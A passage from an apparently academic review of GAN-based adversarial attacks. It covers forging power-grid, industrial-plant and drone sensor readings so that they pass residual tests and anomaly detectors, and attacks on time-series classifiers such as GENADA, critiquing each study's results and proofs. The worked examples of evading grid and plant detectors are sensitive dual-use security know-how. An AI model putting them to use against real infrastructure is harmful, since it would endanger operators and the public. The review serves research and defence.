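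The car drove at no more than 15 kilometres per hour, and each type of object had only ten trials. Jeon and colleagues also don't state a perturbation budget. Their loss rewards only the right steering angle, and their clipping only keeps pixels within the valid range, so the design allows changes that a person would see. The 90% figure therefore isn't comparable with the results of GAP and GenSeg, which depend on strict limits, or with those of PhysGAN, which had to work through a single printed sign.

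## Forged sensor readings and radio signals

Control systems run power grids, factories and drones using sensor readings that people rarely inspect one at a time. A forged reading therefore needs to get past an anomaly detector, a program that raises an alarm when incoming readings look wrong, but it doesn't need to look natural to a person. In false data injection, an attacker replaces true measurements with forged ones that the monitoring system accepts. The attacker could easily mislead the system with an absurd reading or avoid the alarm with a true one, but must do both at once.

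GANs are better suited to forging sensor readings than to attacking images, because a discriminator does nearly the same job as an anomaly detector. In an image attack such as AdvGAN, the discriminator is only a rough substitute for the human eye. An attacker who can't inspect the detector can train a discriminator on intercepted readings and hope that it separates normal from abnormal readings in a similar way. These attacks usually have no perturbation budget, because the operator has no true reading to compare with the forged one.

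### Why forged readings have to agree

Grid operators can't measure everything directly, so they work out the state of the grid from many overlapping measurements. The overlap also lets them check the measurements against each other. Let $m$ be the list of readings, $s$ the state and $h(s)$ the readings that state $s$ should produce. The operator finds the state $\hat{s}$ that fits the readings best. The residual is whatever this state fails to explain, and the residual test adds up the squared residuals:

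$$J = \sum_i \frac{(m_i - h_i(\hat{s}))^2}{\sigma_i^2}.$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the typical error of meter $i$. The alarm goes off when $J$ exceeds a threshold, which the operator might set so that 95% of genuine readings pass.

Suppose two pipes carrying flows of 10 and 5 join into one. Meters on all three pipes show the correct flows of 10, 5 and 15, and each meter has a typical error of 1. There are three readings but only two unknown flows, which leaves one check, with a 95% threshold of 3.84.

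| Readings | Best-fitting flows | $J$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 15 (true) | 10 and 5 | 0 | Accepted |
| 10, 5, 20 | 11.67 and 6.67 | 8.33 | Alarm |
| 10, 5, 18 | 11 and 6 | 3 | Accepted |
| 12, 8, 20 | 12 and 8 | 0 | Accepted |
| 10, 10, 20 | 10 and 10 | 0 | Accepted |

Forging only the third meter's reading to 20 sets off the alarm because no pair of flows is consistent with all three readings. A smaller forgery, to 18, passes because the test allows for ordinary meter errors. The last two forgeries both give a false total of 20, and they pass because the readings add up.

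Shahriar, Khalil and colleagues, in *iAttackGen*, set out the algebra for a linear $h$. An attacker who wants to shift the estimated state by $c$ adds $h(c)$ to the readings. The residual is then

$$m + h(c) - h(\hat{s} + c) = m - h(\hat{s}),$$

which is exactly what it was before the attack. Real grids are not linear, so an exact forgery also requires knowing the current state. In either case, the attacker needs $h$, which depends on the grid's layout and electrical properties, and operators keep those secret. A generator is useful if it can learn from data how the sensors depend on one another.

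Readings can also depend on each other without obeying an exact law. *On GAN-based Data Integrity Attacks Against Robotic Spatial Sensing* (Khatib, Kreidl and colleagues, 2024) studies robots that measure a quantity such as temperature across an area and share their readings, which are similar at neighbouring points. If the readings follow a normal distribution with a known average, an attacker who sees the true values can replace each with the value equally far on the other side of the average. With an average of 20, neighbouring readings of 22 and 23 become 18 and 17. The forged set is exactly as probable as the true one, because every deviation keeps its size and changes sign. In one simulated case, this raised the error in predictions for places the robots hadn't visited by 282%.

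Khatib and colleagues' GAN attacker has a harder task because it has no access to the readings it replaces. They trained it on 3,000 simulated maps and report that it does considerable harm and is hard to detect. The maps all came from one simple statistical model, so real terrain might be harder to imitate.

### Learning the relations from past readings

Costilla-Enriquez and Weng (2021), in *Exposing Cyber-Physical System Weaknesses by Implicitly Learning their Underlying Models*, assume an attacker who has past readings and can overwrite current ones but doesn't know $h$. They use a Wasserstein GAN, whose discriminator $D$ gives each sample a score of any size instead of a probability, which makes training more stable. The generator takes the current readings $m$ and outputs a forged set $\tilde{m}$. Going by their explanation, it minimises

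$$-D(\tilde{m}) + \|\tilde{m} - A(\tilde{m})\|_2^2 - w\, d(m, \tilde{m}).$$

The first term rewards forgeries that the discriminator scores as real. The other two are what Costilla-Enriquez and Weng call regularisation terms:

- $A$ is an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. After training on genuine readings, it should reproduce consistent sets well and inconsistent sets badly, so its error can stand in for the residual that the attacker can't compute.
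- $d$ is the distance between the forged readings and the true ones. Rewarding it pushes the generator to mislead the operator instead of copying its input.

The published formula adds the distance term instead of subtracting it, which would favor forged readings close to the true ones. This is probably a misprint, since according to the text the term should make the forged readings as different as possible.

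They tested the attack on five standard simulated grids, using a year of hourly conditions for each. A "bus" is a junction in the grid. The table shows how often forged readings passed a residual test calibrated to accept 95% of genuine readings.

| Simulated grid | With the autoencoder term | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 9-bus | 95.5% | 63.7% |
| 14-bus | 95.7% | 81.1% |
| 57-bus | 89.3% | 61.0% |
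| 118-bus | 97.0% | 54.3% |
| 300-bus | 91.0% | 70.6% |

On its own, the discriminator evidently didn't learn the relations between sensors precisely enough. It can give a high score to readings that are individually plausible and nearly consistent with each other, but the residual test is sensitive to small discrepancies. On three of the grids, forgeries made with the autoencoder term passed the test about as often as genuine readings would.

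On the 9-bus grid, Costilla-Enriquez and Weng also varied the threshold and found that forged readings passed more often than genuine noisy ones. They present this as a strength, but it means the forged readings agree with each other more closely than real meter readings do. An operator could add a second alarm for readings that agree too closely.

A pass rate also doesn't measure how much a forgery distorts the operator's estimates. A forgery that barely differed from the true readings would still count as a success in the table. The paper shows large changes in the estimated voltages for individual examples but gives no average.

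#### What the guarantee covers

Costilla-Enriquez and Weng offer a proof that their forged readings have the same distribution as real ones and will therefore pass the test. The proof assumes that training makes the two distributions converge and that the weight $w$ shrinks to zero as they do. In the actual training, Costilla-Enriquez and Weng adjust $w$ to keep the distance term at about half the size of the discriminator's score. The proof therefore doesn't cover the generator in the experiments, because it applies only to a generator that is no longer rewarded for misleading anyone.

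#### Learning from finished attacks

Shahriar and colleagues trained their generator to imitate attacks instead of normal readings. They described a simulated 30-bus grid with 112 sensors as a set of constraints and used a solver to find 120 attacks that provably pass the residual test. Each attack is a list of amounts to add to the readings. The discriminator learns to tell these lists from generated ones, so it judges whether an attack resembles the solver's, not whether the operator's detector would catch it. The purpose is to help defenders, since solvers become very slow on large grids and a generator could help engineers survey possible attacks more quickly.

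Most of the generator's raw output failed the test, for much the same reason as the Wasserstein GAN did without its autoencoder. So Shahriar and colleagues added a step that replaces each generated attack with the nearest one that fits the grid's layout. In the pipe example, this step would turn "add 5 to the third meter" into "add 1.67 to each of the first two meters and 3.33 to the third". After this correction, every generated attack passed.

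But random numbers also passed after the same correction, so the GAN was unnecessary for stealth alone. The GAN did help when the attack had to use few sensors. Shahriar and colleagues removed the smallest changes from each attack and corrected the result again, up to five times. Almost no random attacks survived this trimming, while many of the GAN-generated ones did.

In one example on a 14-bus grid, trimming cut the number of forged sensors from 28 to 7 but lowered the "attack impact" only from 74.25 to 71.36. This score is the $L_2$ norm of the changes, which depends mostly on the largest ones, so removing the smallest was bound to lower it only slightly. The score doesn't measure damage to the grid. The correction step also requires the grid's secret layout, which Costilla-Enriquez and Weng's attacker doesn't need.

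### Detectors that watch readings over time

The residual test looks at one moment, but a factory's detector can also compare each reading with what came before. Feng, Li and colleagues (2017), in *A Deep Learning-based Framework for Conducting Stealthy Attacks in Industrial Control Systems*, tested their attack against a detector that forecasts the next readings from the previous ten. One version raises an alarm when a single forecast is too far off. The other keeps a running total of the errors,

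$$H_t = \max(0,\; H_{t-1} + r_t - \mu - \omega),$$

where $r_t$ is the latest forecast error, $\mu$ the average error in normal operation and $\omega$ an allowance. Suppose $\mu$ is 1, $\omega$ is 0.5 and an attack causes an error of 2 at every step. A detector with a limit of 3 on single errors would never notice, but the running total grows by 0.5 each time and reaches a threshold of 4 on the eighth reading.

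Feng and colleagues' attacker also uses a Wasserstein GAN. The generator takes the recent history of true readings and the history containing its own earlier forgeries, and outputs the next forged readings. It needs the second history because the detector forecasts from the readings it received, so past forgeries affect what the detector will accept next. The discriminator substitutes for the hidden detector, which the attacker never queries. Another loss term rewards the generator for shifting a reading by the amount the attacker chose.

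The first test used recordings from a laboratory gas pipeline, and the attack aimed to report a pressure 4 or 8 units too low on a scale of about 0 to 40. The shift was within one unit of its target more than 80% of the time, and the forged readings set off fewer alarms than the genuine ones. However, the recordings contain far more abrupt manual changes than a normal plant would have. The detector treats these changes as anomalies, which made it easy for the forged readings to set off fewer alarms.

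The second test used recordings from a small water-treatment plant built for research. Feng and colleagues started the attack at 1,000 random moments and counted it as successful if the forged readings would have started a dosing pump at the wrong time before any alarm went off. The plant sends readings every second, so a false-alarm rate of 1% means about 36 false alarms an hour.

| Detector | Expected false alarms | Successful attacks |
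|---|---|---|
| Single errors | None in the training data | Nearly all |
| Single errors | 1% of readings | About 40% |
| Running total | One an hour | About 80% to 90% |
| Running total | One every three minutes | About 20% |

The attack's success depends heavily on how many false alarms the operator will tolerate. The settings that stopped most attacks would produce hundreds of false alarms a day, and staff would probably start to ignore the alarms. A better forecast would help more than a stricter threshold, because smaller forecast errors during normal operation allow a lower threshold with the same number of false alarms.

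Two choices in the experiment favoured the attacker. The generator used the previous ten readings, the same number as the detector, and a real attacker wouldn't know that number. The experiment also used recorded data instead of a running plant. Feng and colleagues added their own rule to work out when a pump would start, so later readings never reflected the pump's effect on the water.

### Controlling only some of the sensors

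A generator that outputs every reading is useful only to an attacker who can overwrite all of them. Costilla-Enriquez and Weng's attack on the 118-bus grid replaces 744 measurements at once. Most intruders would control far fewer, and their forged readings would have to be consistent with the true readings they can't change.

In the pipe example, the size of the shift an attacker can hide depends on which meters they control. With the third meter alone, the largest shift that passes is about 3.4. With the second and third meters, the attacker can report 10, 10 and 20, or any other false flow in the second pipe, without being detected. Controlling one more meter can therefore remove the limit on an attack, though a different set of the same size might add little.

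Shahriar and colleagues tested this restriction by giving the generator a list of permitted sensors. After repeated correction, at most about 55% of its attacks passed the test. When they listed substations instead, up to 75% passed, because each substation has several sensors and the generator could choose among them. Both rates are well below the 100% for unrestricted attacks, even though the correction step still used the full layout of the grid.

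Feng and colleagues found a smaller drop in success when the attacker compromised fewer channels. With the detector raising one false alarm an hour, the attack on the water plant succeeded about 90% of the time when the attacker had compromised every channel in that stage of the plant, and about 80% when they had compromised only the two sensors they wanted to forge. Feng and colleagues suggest that much of what the control commands were can be inferred from the sensors' past readings. A forecasting detector also doesn't check exact sums, so it may be less likely than a residual test to flag readings that disagree with each other.

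#### Six channels on a drone

In *Deceptive Skies* (2024), Uludag, Veksler and colleagues forged readings from a drone's accelerometer and gyroscope, which measure acceleration along three axes and rotation around them. They first trained a separate GAN for each of the six channels, then built a joint version that generates several channels together and has a second discriminator to predict whether the drone is taking off, flying or landing.

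They tested the forgeries on recorded flights against two detectors. A convolutional classifier trained on normal, spoofed and jammed readings scored 100% on the test recordings. An autoencoder trained only on normal readings scored 97.3%.

When the attacker forged a single channel, the detectors missed the forgery in about 80% of cases on average. The paper gives this figure as "above 80%" in its abstract and "nearly 80%" in its conclusion. Success generally fell as the attacker forged more channels with separate GANs, the opposite of what the pipe example would suggest. Each GAN had learned only its own channel, so every added forgery was another chance for a mismatch between channels.

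The high single-channel rate may be due as much to weaknesses in the detectors as to the quality of the GAN's forgeries. Five of the six channels still carried true readings, and a detector that checked them closely against the sixth should have detected a signal made from random noise. Both detectors caught forgeries on the accelerometer's Z axis more often than forgeries on the other channels.

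The joint GAN did better than the separate GANs on every combination of channels, but the detector sometimes still caught most of the forgeries. Against the autoencoder, forgeries of the accelerometer's Y and Z axes together succeeded 5.35% of the time with separate GANs and 22.68% with the joint one. The joint GAN's readings also varied much less than real ones, and different inputs gave similar outputs. This looks like partial mode collapse, which a simple check on how much the readings vary might detect.

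### Would an old recording work as well?

None of these studies of grids, plants and drones compares its generator with a replay attack, in which the attacker records genuine readings and sends them again later. The comparison matters because replayed readings already have the physical consistency that the generators are trained to imitate. Readings recorded from a grid yesterday are consistent with its physics, so they pass the residual test as often as any other genuine readings. They also mislead the operator if conditions have since changed.

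Costilla-Enriquez and Weng's attacker has past readings and can overwrite current ones, so it could replay the old readings. If the test is set to accept 95% of genuine readings, it should accept replayed ones about 95% of the time, at least as often as it accepted the GAN's readings on the 57-bus and 300-bus grids. A replay should also work against the drone, because Uludag and colleagues' attacker has recordings of normal flight in all six channels. Their convolutional detector classified all the genuine test readings correctly, so these recordings should pass nearly every time.

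A replay has weaknesses that a generator could avoid. The old readings may contradict the sensors that the attacker doesn't control, or the commands that the controller has just sent. The readings may also jump visibly where the recording begins. The attacker can't choose the false value, except by finding a recording that contains it. Feng and colleagues' generator is the most likely to do something that a replay can't, because it follows the current readings and shifts them by a chosen amount.

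#### An attacker with no readings at all

An attacker who has never seen the data cannot replay it. *GAN-GRID* (Efatinasab, Brighente and colleagues, 2024) considers this case. The target is a classifier that predicts whether a grid will stay stable, rather than an anomaly detector, and the attacker wants to make it predict "stable" whatever the real conditions are. The attacker can send data to the classifier and see its predictions, but has no genuine readings and no access to the classifier's internals.

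GAN-GRID's generator starts from random noise and learns from the classifier's outputs, using a form of trial and error to adjust the noise. Despite its name, GAN-GRID is not a GAN, because the classifier, whose weights stay fixed, takes the discriminator's place.

Efatinasab and colleagues report a success rate of 0.99 against two classifiers, an LSTM network and XGBoost, which is built from decision trees. Training the generator took about 60 batches of queries for the LSTM and 20 for XGBoost. They describe updating the generator by backpropagation but don't explain how that works with XGBoost, which has no gradients to pass back, as they note when discussing other attacks.

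The 0.99 applies only to the classifier's answer. The study included no anomaly detector, and nothing in the training rewards the generator for producing realistic data. The forged values were visibly smaller than the genuine ones, and Efatinasab and colleagues recommend anomaly detection as a defence. Checking whether each value falls within its normal range might stop many of the forgeries.

The difficulty of the task is also hard to judge. The study doesn't report how often the classifiers labeled random data "stable" before any training, and a generator that always repeated one "stable" example would have scored 100%. Efatinasab and colleagues say that GAN-GRID outperformed attacks such as FGSM and PGD, which left the LSTM with an accuracy of about 38%. Those attacks had to alter real readings within a limit and change the answer from "stable" to "unstable" or the reverse, whereas GAN-GRID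 could generate any data and only had to get the answer "stable".

### Could an attacker set the readings?

The table summarises what the six studies tested and what they allowed the attacker to do.

| Study | Data | Check on the readings | Attacker can overwrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Recorded from test plants | Forecasting detector | Some or all sensor channels |
| Costilla-Enriquez and Weng | Simulated | Residual test | All readings |
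| Shahriar and colleagues | Simulated | Residual test | All or chosen sensors |
| Efatinasab and colleagues | Simulated | None | The classifier's whole input |
| Uludag and colleagues | Recorded flights | Two neural networks | One to six channels |
| Khatib and colleagues | Simulated | Probability of the readings | Messages between robots |

Four of the six studies used simulated data, two used recordings, and none attacked a running system. All six let the attacker write directly into the data. Only the first two in the table report success at several alarm thresholds. The iAttackGen and drone studies used detectors with fixed settings, and none of the first five studies let the operator retrain a detector on forged readings.

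Direct write access is a large assumption. Costilla-Enriquez and Weng call it quite practical to intercept and alter measurements, but they also point out that power companies keep their networks separate from the internet and train staff to protect them. An attacker would have to break into the network, or into enough individual devices, before a generator would be useful. The studies therefore show what an attacker could do after a break-in, but provide no evidence about how likely a break-in is.

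An intruder who controls the channels that carry commands to pumps and valves, as in some of Feng and colleagues' tests, could cause harm by sending commands directly, without forging readings. Forged readings would then serve mainly to hide the damage. Uludag and colleagues describe this use for a hijacked drone, whose owner would keep receiving signs of a normal flight.

#### Attacks through the physical world

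An attacker without write access has to make the sensor itself output the wrong value, which is sometimes possible. Uludag and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers took over real drones by transmitting false GPS signals. A GPS receiver depends on faint radio signals, and anyone nearby can transmit stronger ones.

*Deceptive Skies* forges accelerometer and gyroscope readings, which measure the drone's motion and don't come from a radio signal. To produce a particular forged sequence from outside, an attacker would have to disturb the sensor itself, precisely and many times a second. The GPS experiments don't show that this is feasible, and *Deceptive Skies* inserted the forged values directly into the recorded data. Some of GAN-GRID's inputs, such as how quickly and how strongly consumers react to prices, are even further from a physical signal because no meter measures them directly.

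The physical process also limits which forgeries stay believable for long. A tank can't empty in a second, and starting a pump has to change the flow downstream. A generator can learn such patterns from normal operation, but its forgeries make the process behave abnormally. If a controller responds to a falsely low pressure reading by running a pump, the true pressure rises, and the forged readings have to remain plausible as the gap between them and the true pressure grows. None of the six studies let a real plant, grid or vehicle respond to the forgeries in this way.

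Sensors that the attacker can't alter also make forgery harder. Feng and colleagues recommend measuring the same process with several sensors and checking them against each other. In the pipe example, if a fourth meter that the attacker couldn't alter were added to the second pipe, it would read 5 and expose the forged readings of 10, 10 and 20. How far the attacker could shift the readings without detection would again depend on the meters' errors.

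### Radio signals

Radio spoofing does not require write access, because anyone with a transmitter can send a signal. The attacker tries to make a receiver accept the signal as coming from an authorised device. Some receivers check a signal's physical features as well as its content, since small imperfections in each transmitter leave a recognisable pattern. This check serves the same purpose as the anomaly detector, and the forged signal must still match the authorised device's pattern after travelling through the air.

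Shi, Davaslioglu and Sagduyu proposed a GAN to forge radio signals in 2019. The attacker's transmitter runs the generator and the attacker's receiver runs the discriminator, and the two devices train the GAN together. The discriminator therefore classifies signals that include the distortions they pick up on the way, which a GAN trained on one computer would have to simulate. Uludag and colleagues cite a success rate of 76.2% for this attack. They also cite a 2021 attack by Karunaratne, Krijestorac and Cabric that fooled a radio authentication system more than 90% of the time.

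The natural comparison is again a replay, but a radio replay is much weaker than a replay of stored readings, which can be copied exactly. A replayed radio signal passes through the air twice and picks up the flaws of the attacker's equipment, so the receiver may be able to tell it from the original. A GAN therefore has more room to improve on a replay here than in a power grid. Uludag and colleagues report the 76.2% without the replay's success rate against the same receiver, so the figure doesn't show how much of the success is due to the GAN.

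## Attacks on time-series classifiers

A time-series classifier assigns one label to a sequence of measurements, such as a heartbeat, a day's electricity use or a spoken command. Most attack generators for these classifiers are adapted from image attacks, and few include a discriminator. Those without one rely mainly on a perturbation budget to prevent visible changes, but changes within a budget are easier to see in a sequence than in a photograph.

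### Why small changes show

Suppose five neighbouring points on a smooth curve rise steadily from 0 to 0.20. The table shows two ways of changing every point by 0.1. Both have an $L_\infty$ size of 0.1 and an $L_2$ size of about 0.22.

| | Values | Largest step between neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Every point up | 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 | 0.05 |
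| Alternately up and down | 0.10, −0.05, 0.20, 0.05, 0.30 | 0.25 |

Adding the same small amount to every point in a time series preserves its shape, while alternately adding and subtracting that amount turns a gentle slope into a zigzag. Lp norms give both changes the same size because they don't depend on the order of the points. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) can easily produce the zigzag because it sets the sign of the change at each point separately.

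Time series also have fewer values than images. In Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model, the effect of a perturbation grows with the number of inputs, so a series of 200 points needs a larger change per point than a photograph with 150,000 values. Of the 85 datasets Ismail Fawaz and colleagues attacked, the one with the shortest series, at 24 points each, was among the hardest to attack. They used a perturbation budget of 0.1, and later attacks on time series have used budgets three or four times as large.

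Ismail Fawaz and colleagues described their perturbations as imperceptible, but Sokerin, Anikin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data* that standard attacks leave artefacts that a person or a simple detector can spot. They cite a detector that recognised FGSM and its iterative version with up to 97% accuracy.

One remedy is to penalise jaggedness directly. Sokerin and colleagues describe an earlier attack, SGM, whose fused-lasso penalty adds up the differences between the changes made to neighbouring points. In the example above, the penalty is 0 for the uniform shift and 0.8 for the zigzag. But a smooth bump could still look out of place in a signal that is naturally jagged.

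### Attacking a classifier that has no gradients

*Adversarial Attacks on Time Series* (Karim, Majumdar and Darabi, 2019) adapts Baluja and Fischer's transformation network, which rewrites an input so that the target model ranks a chosen class $t$ first. The adapted network also receives the gradient of the probability of $t$ with respect to the series. The gradient shows which points most affect that probability, so the network should be able to fool the model with smaller changes.

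For an altered series $x'$, the loss is

$$\beta\,\|x' - x\|_2^2 + \|f(x') - r(f(x), t)\|_2^2,$$

where $r$ produces the desired list of class probabilities. It replaces the target's probability with 1.5 times the highest one, then rescales the list to add up to 1. If the model originally gives three classes 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the attacker wants the third, the list becomes 0.6, 0.3 and 0.9, and after rescaling 0.33, 0.17 and 0.5. The other classes keep their order, which should require less distortion than forcing the target's probability to 1. There is no discriminator.

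One of the two target models was a convolutional network. The other was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new series the label of the most similar series in its training data. It measures similarity with dynamic time warping, which stretches and compresses two series along the time axis until they line up as well as possible. For two series $q$ and $c$, the distance is

$$\min_W \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{(i,j) \in W} (q_i - c_j)^2},$$

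where $W$ is a list that pairs points of one series with points of the other, in order. Two heartbeats with the same shape but slightly different timing therefore count as close. The classifier has no weights and its output is a bare label, so it offers no gradient for a generator to learn from.

Karim and colleagues avoided this problem by training a student, a small neural network that imitates the classifier's outputs, much as AdvGAN does with hidden image classifiers. In their black-box setting, the student learns from labels alone. In the white-box setting, it also learns from class probabilities, which they compute by taking the distance to the nearest training series in each class, negating these distances and applying a softmax. For example, if there are two classes and the nearest series in class A is at distance 2 and the nearest in class B at distance 3, class A gets a probability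 of 0.73. The class with the nearest neighbour always gets the highest probability, so the probabilities agree with the classifier's label.

#### What the counts show

They tested the attack on 42 datasets, mostly from sensors and heart recordings, and counted an attack as successful when the target model labelled the original correctly and the altered version wrongly. They report the number of successes for each dataset, not the rate, and the table gives the medians.

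| Target model | How the generator learned | Median successes per dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | Directly from the network | 75.5 |
| Convolutional network | Student trained on labels | 15 |
| Nearest neighbour | Student trained on probabilities | 34.5 |
| Nearest neighbour | Student trained on labels | 35 |

Using a student cut the median for the convolutional network by about 80%. The constructed probabilities made almost no difference for the nearest-neighbour classifier. Karim and colleagues conclude that the convolutional network is more prone to attack, but this holds only if the attacker has its gradients. The convolutional network was harder to fool than the nearest-neighbour classifier when the attack used a student that had seen only labels.

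They also say that all 42 datasets were susceptible. On the Trace dataset, however, three of the four attacks never succeeded and the fourth succeeded once. Choosing a different target class raised the number of successes to between 1 and 37. The label-only attack on the convolutional network succeeded only once on each of several other datasets.

The counts come from the same series that the generator trained on. In a separate test on unseen series, Karim and colleagues found that the attacks ranked in the same order, with direct attacks on the convolutional network producing the most successes.

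The attack does not limit the size of the perturbation, so some successes involve large changes. On StarLightCurves, the direct attack on the convolutional network succeeded 899 times with a root-mean-square change of about 0.04, which would be hard to see. On the same data, the attack on the nearest-neighbour classifier with constructed probabilities succeeded 591 times with a change of 0.67. Series in this archive usually have a standard deviation of about 1, so a change of that size could alter what the series shows.

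The generator also needs a gradient for each new series, which requires a forward and a backward pass through the student, or through the network itself in a direct attack. These passes remove part of the speed advantage over FGSM, but the student is small, and Karim and colleagues expect the attack to run on portable devices.

### GENADA

Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026), in *GENADA*, removed the gradient from the generator's input. Their generator $G$ receives only the series and outputs one number per point, which a hyperbolic tangent squeezes into the range from −1 to 1:

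$$\delta = \varepsilon \tanh(G(x)).$$

GENADA's generator produces a perturbation $\delta$ that changes each point in a time series by at most the budget $\varepsilon$. Training adds $\delta$ to the series, passes the result through the target model, whose weights stay fixed, and adjusts the generator so that the model chooses the wrong label out of two. The name stands for "generative adversarial attack", but GENADA isn't a GAN because it has no discriminator.

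After training, Baronov and colleagues replace the hyperbolic tangent with the sign function, so every point moves by exactly the budget $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.3 and the generator outputs 2, 0.1, −0.1 and −2 for four neighbouring points, the points move by 0.3, 0.3, −0.3 and −0.3.

| | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 | Point 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change during training | 0.29 | 0.03 | −0.03 | −0.29 |
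| Change during the attack | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 |

The perturbation falls gradually in training, by only 0.06 between the middle two points, but drops by 0.6 at once in the attack. The switch makes the perturbation as large as the budget allows, but it also turns smooth perturbations into steps.

The generator has a harder task than FGSM in one respect, because it has to infer the class from the series, whereas FGSM is given the correct label and moves the series away from it. If the generator infers the wrong class, it may push the series further towards the correct label.

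#### Several steps

The iterative version, iGENADA, runs the generator $T$ times. Each run takes the previous run's output as input and moves every point up or down by $\varepsilon/T$, so the final perturbation can take values between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. For example, with $T = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, a point that moves up four times and down once ends 0.18 higher.

Computing gradients for every attack step would use a lot of memory, so Baronov and colleagues compute them only for the last three. They start with a three-step attack and add one step per training epoch until they reach the full number, usually 5 or 15.

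#### Learning from stored attacks

A third version never passes gradients through the target model while the generator trains. Someone with access to the model first runs iterative FGSM on the training series and stores the perturbations $\delta^T$. The generator then learns to reproduce them by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_x\|\delta^S(x) - \delta^T(x)\|_2^2 + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_x\|\delta^S(x)\|_2^2,$$

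where $\delta^S$ is the generator's own perturbation and $\alpha$ sets an optional penalty on its size. This version keeps the hyperbolic tangent during the attack, because the stored perturbations contain intermediate values that a sign function can't copy.

If two similar series have stored changes of +0.3 and −0.3 at the same point, and the generator predicts the same change for both, squared-error loss is minimized by predicting 0, which leaves both series unaltered at that point. More training series would help the generator distinguish such cases. Baronov and colleagues found that the generators worked best on Strawberry, the largest dataset in their study, where the best ones nearly matched the original attack's fooling rate. On GunPoint, with only 50 training series, the weaker generators did much worse.

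They say a perfect copy can't be stronger than the original attack. An imperfect copy can be stronger, either by chance or by smoothing out the original's mistakes, and one of their generator designs beat the original on two Strawberry models.

#### What "black-box" means here

GENADA is a semi-white-box attack in the same sense as AdvGAN. Its trained generator runs in the black-box scenario that Baronov and colleagues describe, where the attacker has neither the target model nor its weights. But standard training needs gradients through the target model at every step, as they acknowledge when introducing the stored-attack version. That version needs the gradients only once. It could avoid them altogether if a query-based attack supplied the perturbations, but Baronov and colleagues don't report results for this.

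They also argue that GENADA suits black-box settings because it works when the generator and the target model have different architectures. But this result isn't evidence of transfer, because a generator can learn from a model's gradients even when their architectures differ.

#### How often it worked

The experiments used three datasets with two classes each: PowerCons (household electricity use), GunPoint (hand movements) and Strawberry (food spectra). The target models were an LSTM (which reads a series one point at a time), a convolutional network called ResCNN and a transformer called PatchTST. Perturbation budgets ranged from 0.3 to 0.4 on normalised series. Iterative FGSM ran for ten steps. The table gives the fooling rates.

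| Data | Target model | FGSM | Iterative FGSM | GENADA | iGENADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerCons | LSTM | 0.361 | 0.113 | 0.185 | 0.674 |
| PowerCons | PatchTST | 0.382 | 0.674 | 0.661 | 0.572 |
| PowerCons | ResCNN | 0.382 | 0.887 | 0.456 | 0.744 |
| GunPoint | LSTM | 0.533 | 0.820 | 0.713 | 0.773 |
| GunPoint | PatchTST | 0.876 | 0.969 | 0.773 | 0.907 |
| GunPoint | ResCNN | 0.064 | 0.989 | 0.873 | 0.773 |
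| Strawberry | LSTM | 0.824 | 0.873 | 0.789 | 0.757 |
| Strawberry | PatchTST | 0.629 | 0.893 | 0.951 | 0.900 |
| Strawberry | ResCNN | 0.227 | 0.969 | 0.973 | 0.530 |

GENADA beat iterative FGSM in three of the nine comparisons, and iGENADA did so in two. The average fooling rates were 0.80 for iterative FGSM, 0.74 for iGENADA, 0.71 for GENADA and 0.48 for FGSM. Baronov and colleagues call the quality comparable, which is fair for several of the pairs. On the PowerCons ResCNN, however, GENADA's fooling rate was far lower than iterative FGSM's, at 0.456 against 0.887.

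iGENADA's largest win, on the PowerCons LSTM, came against an attack that had evidently gone wrong. Iterative FGSM fooled that model less often than a single FGSM step did, when it should normally be stronger. Without this model, iterative FGSM's average rises to 0.88, compared with 0.77 for GENADA and 0.74 for iGENADA.

The comparison also favors the generators because each cell in the table reports the best of several generator architectures, while FGSM has no architecture to choose. The Strawberry test set has 370 series, so GENADA's winning margin is about 21 series on PatchTST and one or two on ResCNN. An attacker who had to pick one architecture in advance would probably do worse than the table suggests, though Baronov and colleagues found that PatchTST was the most reliable choice.

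Once trained, both versions were faster than the gradient attacks. The generated perturbations were sometimes smoother than those of iterative FGSM and sometimes more conspicuous, though Baronov and colleagues judged this from plots and did not measure it.

#### The theorem

They also offer a bound on how far the generator falls short of the best possible attack. Let $F_x(\delta)$ be the target model's loss after perturbation $\delta$, and $\delta_x^*$ the perturbation within the budget that raises this loss most. The theorem states that

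$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[F_x(\delta_x^*) - F_x(G(x))\big] \le \frac{L}{2}\eta^2 + \frac{g^2}{2\mu}.$$

The first term covers the limits of the generator's design. $\eta$ is the largest distance between the best perturbation and the one that an ideally trained generator would produce, and $L$ limits how quickly the loss's gradient can change. The second term covers imperfect training and shrinks with the remaining training gradient $g$, at a rate set by the constant $\mu$.

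The bound needs three assumptions:

- The loss is smooth. Many networks violate this at isolated points, though Baronov and colleagues argue that it holds well enough in practice.
- The generator can come as close as desired to the best perturbation for every possible series. This is much stronger. Where two opposite perturbations are almost equally good, a tiny change in the series can switch the best one from one to the other, and a continuous network can't follow that jump everywhere.
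- Training satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which the gradient can vanish only at the best achievable loss. This rules out training that gets stuck at a mediocre generator, which is one of the main things that could go wrong.

The proof also has a gap because the first term leaves out the slope of the loss at the best perturbation. That slope is zero if the best perturbation lies well inside the budget, but attacks usually gain by using the whole budget. For example, for a single point with a budget of 1 and a loss equal to $\delta$, the best perturbation is 1. A generator that outputs 0.9 falls short by 0.1, but the first term is 0 because $L = 0$ for a straight line. Repairing the proof would add a term of up to $\eta$ times the length of the gradient, so the shortfall could shrink in proportion to $\eta$ rather than $\eta^2$.

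The theorem also doesn't cover replacing the hyperbolic tangent with the sign function after training. It gives a reason to expect a better generator and longer training to help, but it can't predict the fooling rates in the table.

### Training an attack to stay hidden

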